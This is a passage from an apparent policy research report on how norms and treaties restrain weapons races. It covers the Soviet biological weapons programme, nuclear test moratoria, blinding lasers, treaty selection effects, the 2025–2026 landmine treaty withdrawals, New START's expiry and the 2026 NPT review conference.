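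Sukin is right that no state has broken the norm, but frequent threats could still make nuclear use seem more normal. So far the threats seem mainly to have become less effective. ICDS's *Russia's Nuclear Signalling Problem* (2026) observes that fear of escalation appears to have limited Western aid early in the war and to have faded since, as governments sent weapons they had once considered too provocative. This is evidence that people believe Russia less, not that they find nuclear use more acceptable. Perkovich warns that people who have heard too many empty threats may fail to prepare for a real one.

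In *Nuclear Shibboleths*, Goddard and Larkin (2025) consider what would happen to the norm if nuclear warheads became smaller and more accurate. Greater accuracy would remove much of the objection if leaders hold back because nuclear weapons kill too many civilians, but it should make no difference if they hold back because any nuclear use is taboo. Goddard and Larkin add that leaders argue about which norm applies, so a government could defend a small nuclear strike as the humane choice. Cohen's audience was not losing a war when it rejected a similar argument in 1965, so a government that is losing one might respond differently.

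## Case histories of restraint in developing and testing weapons

Leaders who held back from using nuclear weapons knew the whole world would notice an explosion. A government that develops a weapon in a laboratory can hope to keep it secret for years, so development is a harder test of a norm. The Soviet Union developed biological weapons despite the norm against them, and former insiders have since revealed a good deal about how.

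### An American renunciation and a treaty without inspectors

On 25 November 1969 President Nixon announced that the United States would give up biological weapons. His order, published by the Office of the Historian as *National Security Decision Memorandum 35*, kept chemical weapons as a deterrent. It limited biological work to defence, but allowed some research on offensive uses if defence required it. An outsider would have had trouble telling such research from a weapons programme.

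Wampler (2001), in *The Nixon Administration's Decision to End U.S. Biological Warfare Programs*, traces the decision through declassified papers. The Vietnam War had already made such weapons controversial, and defence secretary Melvin Laird asked for a review because he expected more public criticism. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist, argued in studies he gave to the White House that biological weapons were dangerous to keep and of little use. But secret American trials had shown that the weapons could kill on a huge scale. Issues in Science and Technology's *Biological warfare* suggests that Nixon hoped to persuade poorer countries that the weapons weren't worth having, before any of them acquired this cheap rival to the atomic bomb.

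Britain had proposed a separate treaty on biological weapons that July, and its draft banned research and provided for inspections. *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (Leitenberg, 2014) reports that the Soviet Union opposed a separate treaty until 1971, then negotiated the final text with the United States, and that the two countries removed both provisions. Governments signed the Biological Weapons Convention in April 1972, and it came into force in March 1975.

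The CIA defied Nixon's order by keeping a small stock of germs and toxins, including 100 grams of anthrax. A Senate committee exposed this in 1975, but no Soviet body was independent enough to expose its own government's violations.

### What the Soviet Union built

The Soviet Union had worked on biological weapons since 1928, but by the late 1960s it was making little progress. *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas, 2016) gives two likely reasons. Senior officers had come to think nuclear weapons were far superior, and Soviet biology had not recovered after the agronomist Trofim Lysenko persuaded Stalin to suppress genetics. Igor Domaradskij, a scientist in the programme, later claimed that the military had considered closing it.

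Yuri Ovchinnikov, an ambitious biochemist with good contacts in the Communist Party, helped to rescue the Soviet biological weapons program. He and a few colleagues told the leadership that genetic engineering could produce better weapons. They also wanted military funding for molecular genetics. At the end of 1971, a few months before the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention, the Central Committee approved a massive expansion of the program.

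Leitenberg counts 40 to 50 Soviet germ-weapons facilities, spread across three ministries and a supposedly civilian organisation called Biopreparat. At least seven or eight plants could together have begun producing thousands of tons of germ agents within a year of an order. By 1990 Soviet scientists had tested 13 agents and the means of delivering them.

The purpose of the Soviet biological weapons program is much less clear. The stockpile still consisted of older strains without genetic modification, and the aircraft meant to carry them could not reach any part of the United States except Alaska. Leitenberg infers that the targets were in Europe and China, but he has found no plan for using the weapons. The Soviet Union spent twenty years building a weapon whose use nobody has been able to establish, which is a reason to be cautious about the common explanation that states show restraint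 because a weapon has no military use.

### How the secret lasted

Managers did not officially tell most of the staff what their work was for. According to slides from the University of Maryland (2013), they told outsiders that Biopreparat's institutes did civilian work, although only about 15 per cent of the work was civilian. They told some employees that the work was defensive, and revealed its real purpose only to a small group. At Vector, a virus institute with 4,200 staff, that group had 30 members.

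If each of those 30 had a 1 per cent chance of exposing the programme, the chance that at least one would do so was only 26 per cent. If all 4,200 had known, exposure would have been almost certain. Many others must have guessed, and Domaradskij thought only a child could fail to understand what the work was for. But a guess is less useful to a foreign government than a document.

Biopreparat scientists also say that nobody told them about the convention. *Pravda* reported that it had come into force but did not print the articles that said what it banned, so these scientists had no chance to internalise the norm. Scientists at the military institutes did know about the ban, but their superiors gave them a reason to think that the norm no longer applied by telling them that the Americans were cheating and that their job was to defend the motherland.

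An accident nearly exposed the Soviet biological weapons programme in April 1979, when anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk. The wind carried them over part of the city and six villages, and at least 66 people died. Soviet officials blamed infected meat, which was believable because anthrax also occurs naturally in livestock. When American diplomats complained, the Soviet foreign ministry accused them of harming the Biological Weapons Convention.

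*The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, the Federation of American Scientists' summary of Leitenberg and Zilinskas's 2012 history, reports that American intelligence on the programme was poor throughout the 1970s. By the early 1980s, American officials were nevertheless convinced that the Soviet Union was cheating. A declassified document at the Reagan Library alleges violations from 1972 onwards, along with the use of lethal agents in Afghanistan and South-East Asia. The charge of cheating was right, but the American case also included fungal poisons that, according to the University of Maryland slides, the Soviet Union never produced. Making a false accusation makes it harder for a government to persuade others of its accurate claims.

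Outsiders detected the Soviet biological weapons programme in stages, first through suspicion, then through an ambiguous accident, and then through defectors' testimony. Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain in October 1989. *Bioweapons from Russia*, in Issues in Science and Technology, says that outsiders learned the full size of the programme only from his defection and another in 1992.

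Pasechnik defected more than 14 years after the convention came into force. With the standard payoffs used earlier, such a distant penalty would deter a government only if it expected the penalty and had a discount factor above 0.95.

### What Soviet leaders believed about the Americans

Inspections of American laboratories might have reassured the Soviet leadership if it thought the United States was cheating, a situation something like a stag hunt. But if it thought the Americans had really stopped, it was exploiting their restraint, as in a prisoner's dilemma, and reassurance would only have encouraged it.

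There is some evidence of Soviet suspicion. In 1967 a secret Soviet decree called for preparations to match what it described as a large and successful American programme, which did exist at the time. After Nixon's announcement, the FBI and the US Army added to the suspicion by having a double agent tell the Soviets that America was secretly continuing. They stopped in mid-1971, once the CIA and the White House found out.

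Bangor Daily News' *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (2012) reports that Leitenberg and Zilinskas thought this deception might have led the Soviet Union to expand its anthrax production. By 2014 Leitenberg had concluded that the deception did not affect the decision to violate the convention. The officials and scientists he interviewed had never heard of it, and it does not appear in the Central Committee papers he obtained. But those papers date from 1986 onwards, and the original files on the 1971 decision are still secret.

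The need for research money is a better-supported explanation for the expansion than fear of the Americans. Soviet intelligence never found an American site where the secret work could have been done, and officers who briefed the scientists about an American threat offered no evidence for it. The claim was still useful, and as late as 1990 the Politburo member responsible for the arms industry repeated it in a memo to Mikhail Gorbachev describing the Soviet programme. Some officials may have believed it while others merely found it convenient, in which case better information about the United States would have reassured only those who believed it.

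### Discovery without punishment

In the spring of 1990, Britain and the United States privately asked the Soviet Union to close its biological weapons programme. Biopreparat helped draft the denial, and its deputy director, Ken Alibek, delivered it to the foreign ministry. The deputy minister who received it told Alibek he knew "that none of what is written here is true". American and British officials raised the matter up to fifteen times over the next year or so. Gorbachev kept denying that the programme existed, although Politburo documents show that he knew about it.

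The Politburo had begun discussing the programme in 1986, three years before Pasechnik defected. According to the University of Maryland slides, it expected inspectors to arrive under a future treaty on chemical weapons. It planned to destroy the stockpiles and the bomb-filling machines but keep the research. This is what one would expect from a government calculating its chances of getting caught. The prospect of inspections led it to give up what inspectors could most easily recognise, though the military still won repeated delays.

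Under American pressure, President Yeltsin publicly admitted in 1992 that the Soviet Union had run an offensive biological weapons programme and that it had continued until that March. He promised to abolish it and dismiss its leaders, but they kept their jobs. In September, Russia agreed to open its military laboratories to Britain and the United States. Russian negotiators then demanded access to American laboratories in return and argued over definitions until the talks collapsed in 1996. Outsiders have still not inspected the three main military sites, and Russia again denies that the programme was offensive.

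A government may decide to obey a norm and then find that it cannot make part of its own military comply. In this case, Soviet officers lied to Gorbachev, and Yeltsin could not get his own orders carried out. Models of repeated games usually leave out this problem because they treat a state as a single player.

The United States did not revive its germ weapons programme after discovering the Soviet one, although discovery would have restarted the race in the simple repeated game. It had stopped before any treaty required it to, and it had nuclear weapons to deter a biological attack, so building germ weapons to punish the Russians would have made little sense. The United States and Britain also had arms treaties and the future of Germany to settle, and they did not want to weaken Gorbachev or, later, Yeltsin.

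The convention survived Soviet cheating because American restraint didn't depend on Soviet restraint. For the same reason, it failed to deter the Soviet Union, which could cheat without ending American restraint.

### The verification protocol

From 1995 to 2001, diplomats negotiated a protocol that would have added inspections and declarations to the Biological Weapons Convention. The George W. Bush administration rejected it in July 2001. American officials doubted that inspections could verify compliance, and worried that they would expose defensive research and companies' commercial secrets. This case fits well with Coe and Vaynman's argument that inspection can reveal too much.

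The American doubts had some basis. A fermenter can make vaccine or anthrax, and Soviet officials lied to the first foreign visitors about what they were seeing. But the visits to former Soviet sites between 1991 and 1994 did confirm what Britain and the United States suspected. A defector had told those visitors where to look. Routine inspectors would have known less, although a government would still have had to plan for them asking the right question. Leitenberg, who blames the United States for killing the protocol, concludes that without verification a state can cheat on a major arms treaty for 18 years.

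### Why so few states followed

Very little of the Soviet programme spread to other countries. The University of Maryland slides identify about 10 to 12 scientists who went to Iran, none of them from the four main Biopreparat institutes. Iraq and South Africa ran programmes of their own in the 1980s, but most states with a competent pharmaceutical industry seem never to have tried to start one.

A norm may partly explain states' restraint with germ weapons. The weapons' drawbacks may be another reason, since a cloud of germs depends on the wind, may take days to make anyone ill and can infect the attacker's own side. States with nuclear weapons also had a more reliable way to threaten an enemy. These explanations overlap. If Nixon hoped to convince other governments that germ weapons were useless, and succeeded, his renunciation was partly responsible for their lack of interest. A historian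 who found no enthusiasm for germ weapons in a defence ministry's files from 1980 could not assume that the ministry would have been equally uninterested without the American example.

### Nuclear tests and the limits of fast detection

Monitoring a ban on nuclear tests is much easier, yet the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty has never come into force. It still lacks nine of the ratifications it requires, including those of the United States, China and Russia, which withdrew its ratification in 2023.

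The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty has not entered into force, but states mostly behave as if it had. They had carried out more than 2,000 nuclear explosions, over half of them American, before the major powers stopped testing. The Soviet Union conducted its last test in 1990, Britain in 1991, the United States in 1992, and France and China in 1996. India and Pakistan tested in 1998 and then announced moratoria.

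North Korea is the main exception. The UN Security Council imposed sanctions five days after the country's first nuclear test in October 2006, so the detection and response lags were very short. North Korea tested five more times, the last in September 2017. It presumably thought a working bomb was worth more than the trade it lost, so the speed of the response made little difference.

The older nuclear powers had less to gain from further testing. The United States learned a great deal from its roughly 1,000 tests and can now maintain its warheads with computer models and small experiments that produce no nuclear chain reaction. It also benefits from a ban, which stops countries with less test data from catching up. American restraint since 1992 is therefore weak evidence of a norm. China's restraint is better evidence, because China had carried out only 45 tests when it stopped and had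 more to learn from further ones.

On 30 October 2025, President Trump announced that he had ordered the United States to start testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis", citing other countries' testing. His energy secretary said a few days later that the planned tests would not involve nuclear explosions. In early 2026 the United States accused China of conducting a very small nuclear test at its Lop Nur site in June 2020. Data from the international monitoring system and other seismic networks are inconclusive, according to *The CTBT at 30* (2026), a speech by Arms Control Association director Daryl Kimball.

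Fast detection therefore works only for explosions above a certain size. Monitors can detect a large explosion within minutes, but more than five years after the alleged Chinese test, outsiders still can't say whether it happened. On-site inspectors could help, but nobody can demand an inspection until the treaty comes into force. States that have not ratified the treaty have made it harder to settle the accusations that now threaten the moratorium.

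According to Kimball, no state was openly violating the treaty as of October 2026. He expects that an American test would set off a chain of tests by other states. His organisation campaigns for the treaty, so he isn't neutral, but his prediction is plausible because Russia and China would have both a military reason and an excuse to follow. He suggests that the nuclear powers agree on voluntary checks at their test sites in the meantime. An accusation that nobody can check may weaken restraint as much as a real breach, as with the Soviet claims about American germ weapons.

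### Blinding lasers

In October 1995, states meeting in Vienna adopted a protocol against laser weapons specifically designed to blind people permanently. Armies had not yet deployed such weapons widely, but the US Army was developing a laser that a soldier could mount on a rifle, and a Chinese company was offering a portable one for sale. The Pentagon cancelled the American weapon that autumn.

The protocol forbids governments to use or transfer blinding lasers, though it doesn't explicitly forbid them to develop or keep them. It also allows lasers that measure distances, guide bombs or disable sensors, even if they sometimes blind people by accident. Armies thus kept the lasers they valued most and gave up little by accepting the ban. The timing probably helped too. By 1995, few officers had built careers on blinding lasers, and campaigners, led by the International Committee of the Red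 Cross, could describe the injuries vividly before there were many victims.

Armies don't appear to have adopted blinding lasers since they were banned, but proving a breach could be difficult. In 2018 the United States complained that Chinese lasers had caused minor eye injuries to American airmen near Djibouti, which China denied. Even if the complaint was accurate, the injuries wouldn't show that anyone had designed the lasers to blind people.

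### Technologies that nobody pursued

Blinding lasers are one of many inventions that governments or firms could have pursued further and did not. Between about 31 and 38 states, depending on the count, started or considered nuclear weapons programmes, and most gave up. The United States never built a bomb proposed by the physicist Edward Teller that would have been 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union abandoned "death dust", a weapon that would have spread radioactive material, even though an attempt to ban it by treaty had failed.

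In *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022), Katja Grace, who studies the future of AI, also lists civilian technologies that she guesses are valuable but that concerns about safety or ethics have held back. American regulators banned human trials of vaccines against strep A from the 1970s to the 2000s, while strep A killed about 500,000 people a year worldwide. Hardly anyone tries to clone humans or edit their genes before birth, although Grace thinks countries could gain a competitive advantage by doing so and they have not explicitly coordinated to avoid it. When a Chinese scientist edited the genes of babies, China sent him to prison.

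Grace's list is good evidence that people don't inevitably build whatever is profitable, but much weaker evidence that a norm can hold between rivals. The strep vaccine trials stopped because a national regulator had the power to stop them, and no rival country was trying to get the vaccine first. Grace includes nuclear, biological and perhaps chemical weapons, but adds that "maybe these just aren't useful".

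Collections of case histories probably miss many cases of restraint, because a weapon that nobody built may survive only as a few pages in an archive. Historians looking for restraint will also pick up projects that engineers dropped because they were too expensive or didn't work. Plans for nuclear-powered aircraft, for example, ran into both high costs and fear of accidents. We therefore can't work out how often norms succeed from the number of abandoned projects alone. We would also need to know how many equally tempting projects went ahead despite a norm against them.

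### Restraint or lack of interest

The best evidence that a state held back would be a serious proposal from someone who could have built the weapon, a favourable technical assessment, and private minutes in which the people who refused the proposal explained why. It also helps to see what a government does when it no longer has reasons to be indifferent to the weapon.

| Case | Sign that someone wanted the weapon | Evidence that would help settle why they held back |
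|---|---|---|
| American germ weapons after 1969 | Secret trials had shown that they could kill many people | Minutes from 1990 to 1992 showing whether anyone proposed restarting after Pasechnik defected |
| Chinese nuclear tests after 1996 | China had tested far less than its rivals | Weapons designers' requests for more tests, and the reasons leaders gave for refusing |
| Blinding lasers | American and Chinese companies had built working models | Papers on the 1995 cancellation, and any later proposal to revive the weapon |
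| "Death dust" | Three governments had worked on it | Trial results from just before each government stopped |

Genetic engineering provides a partial test of the claim that biological weapons were unattractive. In the 1970s it gave both superpowers reason to think these weapons could become much more useful. The Soviet Union responded with a vast secret programme. The United States was at least as good at genetics and faced no inspectors, but there is no sign that it returned to building biological weapons on a comparable scale. Lack of military interest could still explain this, since the American armed forces preferred other weapons, but the Soviet forces did too. Journalists, legislators and scientists could also expose a secret programme more easily in the United States, so American restraint may owe as much to fear of exposure at home as to any belief that the weapons were wrong.

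## Treaty records across many states, and why some states leave

Comparing many states gives researchers far more evidence than a few case histories do, but the results are hard to interpret because states choose which treaties to join.

### Who keeps the laws of war

The laws of war are a hard test of compliance, since no higher authority can restrain two states that are already fighting. In *When Do States Follow the Laws of War?* (2007), Morrow studied compliance in twentieth-century wars between states. The data rate each state's compliance toward each enemy, from none to full, on issues such as prisoners, bombing and chemical weapons. According to the legal scholar Adam Chilton, who reviewed Morrow's later book on the subject, hardly anyone had tested compliance with these laws statistically before.

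Morrow found that states tended to treat an enemy as the enemy treated them, and that the link was stronger when both had ratified the relevant treaty. Democracies that ratified a treaty were more likely to comply with it, but ratification made no difference to how nondemocracies behaved. He interprets a democracy's ratification as a signal that it already means to comply. If he is right, the treaty may not have changed what the democracy did, but its enemies still learned from the ratification what to expect.

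Compliance was better where individual soldiers had little scope to break the rules. A guard can shoot a prisoner without orders, but a gas attack requires stockpiles, training and a decision by superiors. A government that wants to protect prisoners has to control thousands of people, and its enemy can't easily tell one guard's crime from official policy.

Reciprocity also breaks down when the two sides disagree about what counts as a breach. Morrow (2009), in *The Laws of War as an International Institution*, describes what happened in the Japanese city of Fukuoka, where American incendiary bombs destroyed 22 per cent of the buildings in June 1945. That August, Japanese officers there executed 17 captured American airmen under a 1942 Japanese law that treated air raids on Japan as crimes. After the war, a military commission convicted the officers of murder. Each side thought it was punishing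 an offence. Morrow argues that treaties help by giving enemies the same expectations about each other's conduct, but that they work only if complying is each side's best choice given those expectations.

### The Non-Proliferation Treaty and the selection problem

A treaty can have an excellent record without having any effect. Suppose 190 states can join a treaty that changes nobody's behaviour. Of these, 150 have a 2 per cent chance of seeking the banned weapon and 40 have a 50 per cent chance. If 140 of the first group join but only 10 of the second, about 5 per cent of members will seek the weapon, compared with 38 per cent of non-members. The treaty will seem to have prevented most attempts, although the difference comes entirely from which states joined.

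The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970, is open to this suspicion. Its members promise not to acquire nuclear weapons, except for the five that already had them when it was negotiated. North Korea is the only state to have withdrawn, and no country has built nuclear weapons while subject to the treaty and its inspections, according to CSIS's *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?* But India, Israel and Pakistan built them without ever joining, and Iraq and Libya ran secret weapons programmes while they were members.

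Statistical studies disagree on whether the NPT reduces nuclear proliferation. According to CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT’s Effect on Nuclear Proliferation*, six of 13 studies found that the treaty was associated with less proliferation, and the other seven found mixed results or no significant relationship. The paper also examines whether the data can settle the question. Almost every state is now a member, so few non-members remain for comparison, and several of those stayed out because they wanted nuclear weapons.

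Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu tried to correct for this in 2016. They used each government's record on other treaties to estimate how inclined it was to make such commitments, then compared NPT members with non-members that had similar inclinations. Members were still less likely to pursue nuclear weapons. This is better evidence than a simple comparison, but a government that readily signs treaties may also want nuclear weapons, so selection could still explain some of the difference.

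Different corrections for selection can also give different answers, as they did for an International Monetary Fund rule against restricting certain foreign payments. In 2000 Beth Simmons found that governments that formally accepted the rule were more likely to follow it. Jana von Stein modelled the decision to accept it and concluded in 2005 that selection explained much of the difference. Simmons and Daniel Hopkins replied by matching similar states and still found an effect. None of these methods can fully correct for a motive the researchers haven't measured.

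Correcting for selection can also hide part of a treaty's effect. As in the stag hunt, some governments were reluctant to give up the nuclear option until wide membership and strong inspections gave them reason to think others would comply. A researcher who treats their willingness to join as existing before the treaty will underestimate the treaty's effect.

### Why easy treaties have good records

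Across all subjects, the average treaty seems to achieve little. Hoffman, Baral and colleagues (2022), in *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects*, gathered 224 studies of treaties' effects and pooled the results of the 82 better ones. They found that only trade and finance treaties consistently did what their drafters intended. The team's leader wrote in an article for Democracy Without Borders that they had searched 11 databases and gone through 24,096 records to find the studies.

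Enforcement was the only feature drafters can choose that seemed able to make other treaties more effective. In *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, Poirier and Hoffman are careful to tell policymakers only that it "could" do so. Drafters don't add enforcement at random, and governments that accept it may be more committed to begin with.

Hoffman and colleagues also concluded that successful treaties work through socialisation and norms rather than through slower legal processes. This counts somewhat against Harold Koh's account, in which courts and ministries gradually build an international rule into domestic law. Their conclusion conflicts less with the finding on enforcement than it might seem to, because public criticism is one of the main ways a norm operates and can also count as enforcement. *International law's effects on health and its social determinants*, the protocol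 for a review of this kind, lists "naming and shaming" as a form of enforcement alongside fines and legal penalties.

In the 1990s, many scholars were more optimistic because states mostly keep their treaties even though hardly anyone enforces them. They blamed most breaches on vague wording, weak administration or changed circumstances. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, replied with a story about two school orchestras. One has lost three-quarters of its rehearsals but makes no more mistakes than the other, because it now plays easier pieces. A school board member overlooks the change in pieces and concludes that rehearsals are useless.

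Downs and colleagues measure a treaty's "depth" by how far it makes states depart from what they would have done without it. They illustrate the idea with two countries that would each charge tariffs of 100 per cent without an agreement. With a discount factor of 0.95, the threat of a two-period trade war can sustain a 5 per cent cut. Even the threat of a permanent trade war can't sustain a cut of more than about 37 per cent, because the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefit of cooperating.

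Much of the Cold War's arms control was shallow by this standard. Downs and colleagues point out that SALT I froze land-based missile launchers at the numbers the two sides already had or were building. SALT II would have let each side's nuclear weapons increase by 50 to 70 per cent. Later treaties went deeper, and one cut strategic warheads by about 40 per cent. But the Soviet system was collapsing at the time, so it's hard to say what would have happened without these treaties.

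The Washington Naval Treaty required more, and its members broke it repeatedly. Two American aircraft carriers were nearly 3,000 tons over their limit of 33,000 tons, and one Japanese cruiser was 20 per cent heavier than Japan had announced. American officials missed most of Japan's violations, and domestic politics discouraged a response to those they knew about. Some of the treaty's terms were vague, but misreading them doesn't explain an excess as large as the cruiser's.

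A good compliance record for a norm against a technology race is most informative when members gave up something they wanted. Those members are also the most likely to leave.

### How a norm comes apart

Theories of how norms decline reverse parts of the life cycle that Finnemore and Sikkink described. In 2012 Diana Panke and Ulrich Petersohn argued that a norm starts to disappear when someone violates it and nobody with enough power is willing to punish them. Others then follow, and violations can cascade, much as the norm once spread. A competing norm may replace the old one, or the old one may vanish without a replacement. Panke and Petersohn expect norms to collapse faster when circumstances are changing quickly.

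Nicole Deitelhoff and Lisbeth Zimmermann are less worried by the mere fact that a norm is challenged. In 2020 they distinguished disputes over how a norm applies from disputes over whether it is valid. Two governments that argue about whether tear gas counts as a chemical weapon both assume that chemical weapons are wrong, and their argument may clarify the rule. A government that says armies should be free to use nerve gas weakens the norm, especially if many others agree.

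The two kinds of dispute are harder to separate in practice. A government that rejects a norm has good reason to claim an exception rather than say so, because it will face less criticism. If enough governments claim exceptions, the norm restrains very little, even though none of them has openly rejected it. The norm against landmines is a recent test case.

### What the Mine Ban Treaty achieved

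The 1997 treaty forbids its members to use, make, keep or transfer anti-personnel mines "under any circumstances". Members report on their stocks every year but do not have to accept routine inspections. Campaigners partly make up for the lack of inspections by publishing the *Landmine Monitor*, an annual survey of who still uses mines.

Members have destroyed more than 55 million stockpiled mines. Few governments still lay them, though Russia has used huge numbers in Ukraine since 2022 and Myanmar's army has continued to use them. Neither country belongs to the treaty. Members have mostly complied, but Greece and Ukraine missed their deadlines for destroying stocks, and Human Rights Watch reported evidence that Ukrainian forces scattered mines around the town of Izium in 2022.

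The norm against anti-personnel mines also seems to have affected some states that never joined the treaty banning them. The United States has exported hardly any of these mines since 1992 and has barely used them since the Gulf War of 1991. It had other weapons for the wars it was fighting, so this is only weak evidence that the norm restrained it. In November 2024 it agreed to supply such mines to Ukraine, although the treaty prohibited Ukraine from accepting them.

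Finland is the best evidence that the treaty changed what a government did. It refused to join in the 1990s because it relied on mines to defend its long border with Russia. It joined in 2012 and destroyed about a million mines by the end of 2015. Finland had wanted the weapon and gave it up, so selection can't easily explain this, though the threat from Russia also seemed lower then than during the Cold War.

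Members had also argued for years about how the ban applied. They disagreed over whether it covered anti-vehicle mines with fuses so sensitive that a person could set them off. No member left because of these arguments, as Deitelhoff and Zimmermann would expect.

### Five departures

On 18 March 2025 the defence ministers of Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland jointly recommended leaving the treaty. Finland announced two weeks later that it would leave too.

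| State | Joined | Gave notice | Withdrawal took effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estonia | 2004 | 27 June 2025 | 27 December 2025 |
| Latvia | 2005 | 27 June 2025 | 27 December 2025 |
| Lithuania | 2003 | 27 June 2025 | 27 December 2025 |
| Finland | 2012 | 10 July 2025 | 10 January 2026 |
| Poland | 2012 | 20 August 2025 | 20 February 2026 |

All five governments said the threat from Russia had grown and that their armies needed every available means of defence. Russia, which had never accepted the ban, was using mines against Ukraine on a vast scale. Finland's prime minister, Petteri Orpo, said his country faced no immediate military threat, so Finland was preparing for a possible war. The governments also promised to keep following the laws of war and to protect civilians.

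The treaty bans mines in all circumstances because most armies that lay them believe they have a good reason. A government that says the ban should not bind a country facing invasion is therefore rejecting the treaty's central idea. The promise makes such a government's position look like a dispute over how the norm applies, since it doesn't claim that every army should be free to scatter mines.

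Landmines also have a long consequence lag. They may slow an invader in the first week of a war and injure a farmer thirty years later. At a discount factor of 0.9 a year, an injury in thirty years counts for 4 per cent of its full weight, so the norm has to make governments give it more weight than that. Governments that think a war may come soon are likely to discount the injury even more heavily.

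The International Committee of the Red Cross and many treaty members criticised the departures. Norway, which also borders Russia, kept to the ban and said it regretted Finland's decision. Ukraine told the United Nations in July 2025 that it was suspending its obligations. The treaty doesn't provide for suspension, and a member's withdrawal can't take effect while that member is at war. Several governments objected to the suspension. The Marshall Islands and Tonga joined the treaty that year, and about 160 members remained after the five had left.

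Under this report's definition of norm erosion, compliance and belief have fallen among a group of exposed states, while criticism elsewhere has continued. This fits Deitelhoff and Zimmermann's argument that rejecting a norm weakens it. It fits less neatly with Panke and Petersohn's argument about states copying a fellow member that got away with a breach, because the five states were responding to a rival that had never been bound.

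The five also left openly, giving their neighbours six months' notice, instead of secretly making mines while they were still members. The treaty has no inspectors, so a few stores would have been easy to hide. Their open exit is consistent with Morrow's results on democracies, and it suggests that officials still felt bound to keep their promise even after they had stopped believing in the ban.

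By the middle of 2025, Finland and Lithuania were planning to produce mines. When Poland's withdrawal took effect in February 2026, its prime minister, Donald Tusk, said the country would soon be able to mine its eastern border within 48 hours. Polish officials said they would lay mines only if a Russian attack seemed likely. Stockpiling mines behind a border is easier to reverse than laying them, but it also gives the army training, suppliers and budgets that make it harder to rejoin the ban later.

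Lithuania had already left the 2008 Convention on Cluster Munitions, which bans weapons that scatter small bombs over a wide area. Many of these bombs fail to explode and later act like mines. Lithuania gave notice in September 2024, also citing the threat from Russia, and on 6 March 2025 it became the first member to leave. The United States, which had never joined, had been sending cluster munitions to Ukraine since 2023, and some members criticised this only mildly or not at all.

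The four defence ministers made their recommendation on mines twelve days after Lithuania's exit took effect. Leaving one ban may have made it easier to consider leaving another, though the war could explain both decisions. The pressure has continued. *Key Developments in Humanitarian Disarmament* (Yusupov, 2026) reports that threats of new cluster munition purchases and proliferation arose in the months before August 2026.

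### New START's inspectors were not enough

New START had closer monitoring than the Mine Ban Treaty but did not last as long, which suggests that poor monitoring was not the main problem. The United States and Russia signed New START in 2010, and it limited each to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads. Each could carry out up to 18 inspections a year on the other's territory. They also exchanged data on their forces twice a year and notified each other when missiles moved.

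Downs and colleagues' idea of depth helps interpret New START's early success. When the treaty came into force in 2011, Russia declared 1,537 deployed warheads, already just below the limit. The United States had 1,800 and had to make cuts. The treaty therefore required little of Russia at first, though it stopped either side from building up its deployed forces later.

The monitoring broke down before the limits did. Inspections stopped in March 2020 because of the pandemic, and in August 2022, six months after invading Ukraine, Russia refused to let them resume. In February 2023 President Putin suspended Russia's participation but said it would respect the limits. Both governments soon stopped sharing data. Neither announced a build-up beyond the limits, but American officials could no longer verify Russia's numbers as they had before, so the last three years are poor evidence of either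 cheating or internalised restraint.

New START expired on 5 February 2026. The United States and Russia had already used the one extension it allowed, so they would have needed a new agreement to continue. In September 2025 Putin offered to keep to the limits for another year if the United States did the same, but they reached no formal agreement before the deadline. President Trump wanted a new treaty, and American officials had long complained that New START did not limit China's growing arsenal.

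Through inspections, each side had learned how many warheads the other deployed. But inspections couldn't make the two sides want the same limits after their relations had collapsed. They also depended on the cooperation they were supposed to support, so Russia could end most of the monitoring with an announcement. A model that treats the detection lag as fixed leaves out the possibility that a government losing interest in a norm can lengthen the lag itself.

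### The Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2026

NPT members usually hold a conference every five years to review the treaty. At the one in April and May 2026, diplomats from 130 states failed to agree on a final document after four weeks, according to Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026). The main dispute was over a sentence saying Iran could never seek, develop or acquire nuclear weapons. The United States insisted on naming Iran. Iran rejected this, and objected that the draft no longer condemned American and Israeli attacks on its nuclear sites, which were under international inspection.

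The 2015 and 2022 conferences had also failed, the first over a proposed Middle East zone free of weapons of mass destruction and the second over Russia's occupation of a Ukrainian nuclear power station. Goodman (2026), in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, points out that a single regional issue caused each deadlock, and thinks that such conferences should not focus on them. Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) describes a deeper problem. Russia alone blocked agreement in 2022, but several states were prepared to do so in 2026, and the five recognised nuclear powers were divided.

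Chatham House's reading fits better with what negotiators had already cut from the draft. By the last day, the draft no longer expressed concern about North Korea's nuclear programme or called on the United States and Russia to negotiate a successor to New START, according to Geo News' *UN nuclear nonproliferation talks fail after four weeks of negotiations* (2026). Even without the argument over Iran, members could have agreed only on a document that left out some of the hardest subjects.

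Failing to agree on a document is much less serious than breaking the treaty. Delegates said they supported its main aims, and the quarrel over Iran was about who had violated shared rules. Deitelhoff and Zimmermann would class most of this as a dispute over application. But the conference's president, Do Hung Viet, called a third failure "disastrous for this regime", and members were still divided six months later over disarmament, proliferation and peaceful uses of nuclear technology, according to *The fault lines that persist six months on* (Khotcholava, 2026).

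The attacks on Iran may do more harm than the missing document. A state considering nuclear weapons could conclude that inspection makes its sites easier to bomb, a drawback that Coe and Vaynman describe. North Korea, which left the treaty and built weapons, has not suffered such an attack. Other states could instead conclude that being suspected of seeking a bomb is dangerous.

### What came before the erosion

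The three treaties had some of the same problems before they weakened.

| Treaty | Changed threat | Rival outside the treaty | Who moved first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mine Ban Treaty | Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine | Russia | Poland and the Baltic states, jointly |
| New START | The same war, and China's growing arsenal | China | Russia, by suspending its participation |
| NPT | Iran's nuclear advances and the attacks on it | India, Israel, Pakistan and North Korea | North Korea, with no followers by mid-2026 |

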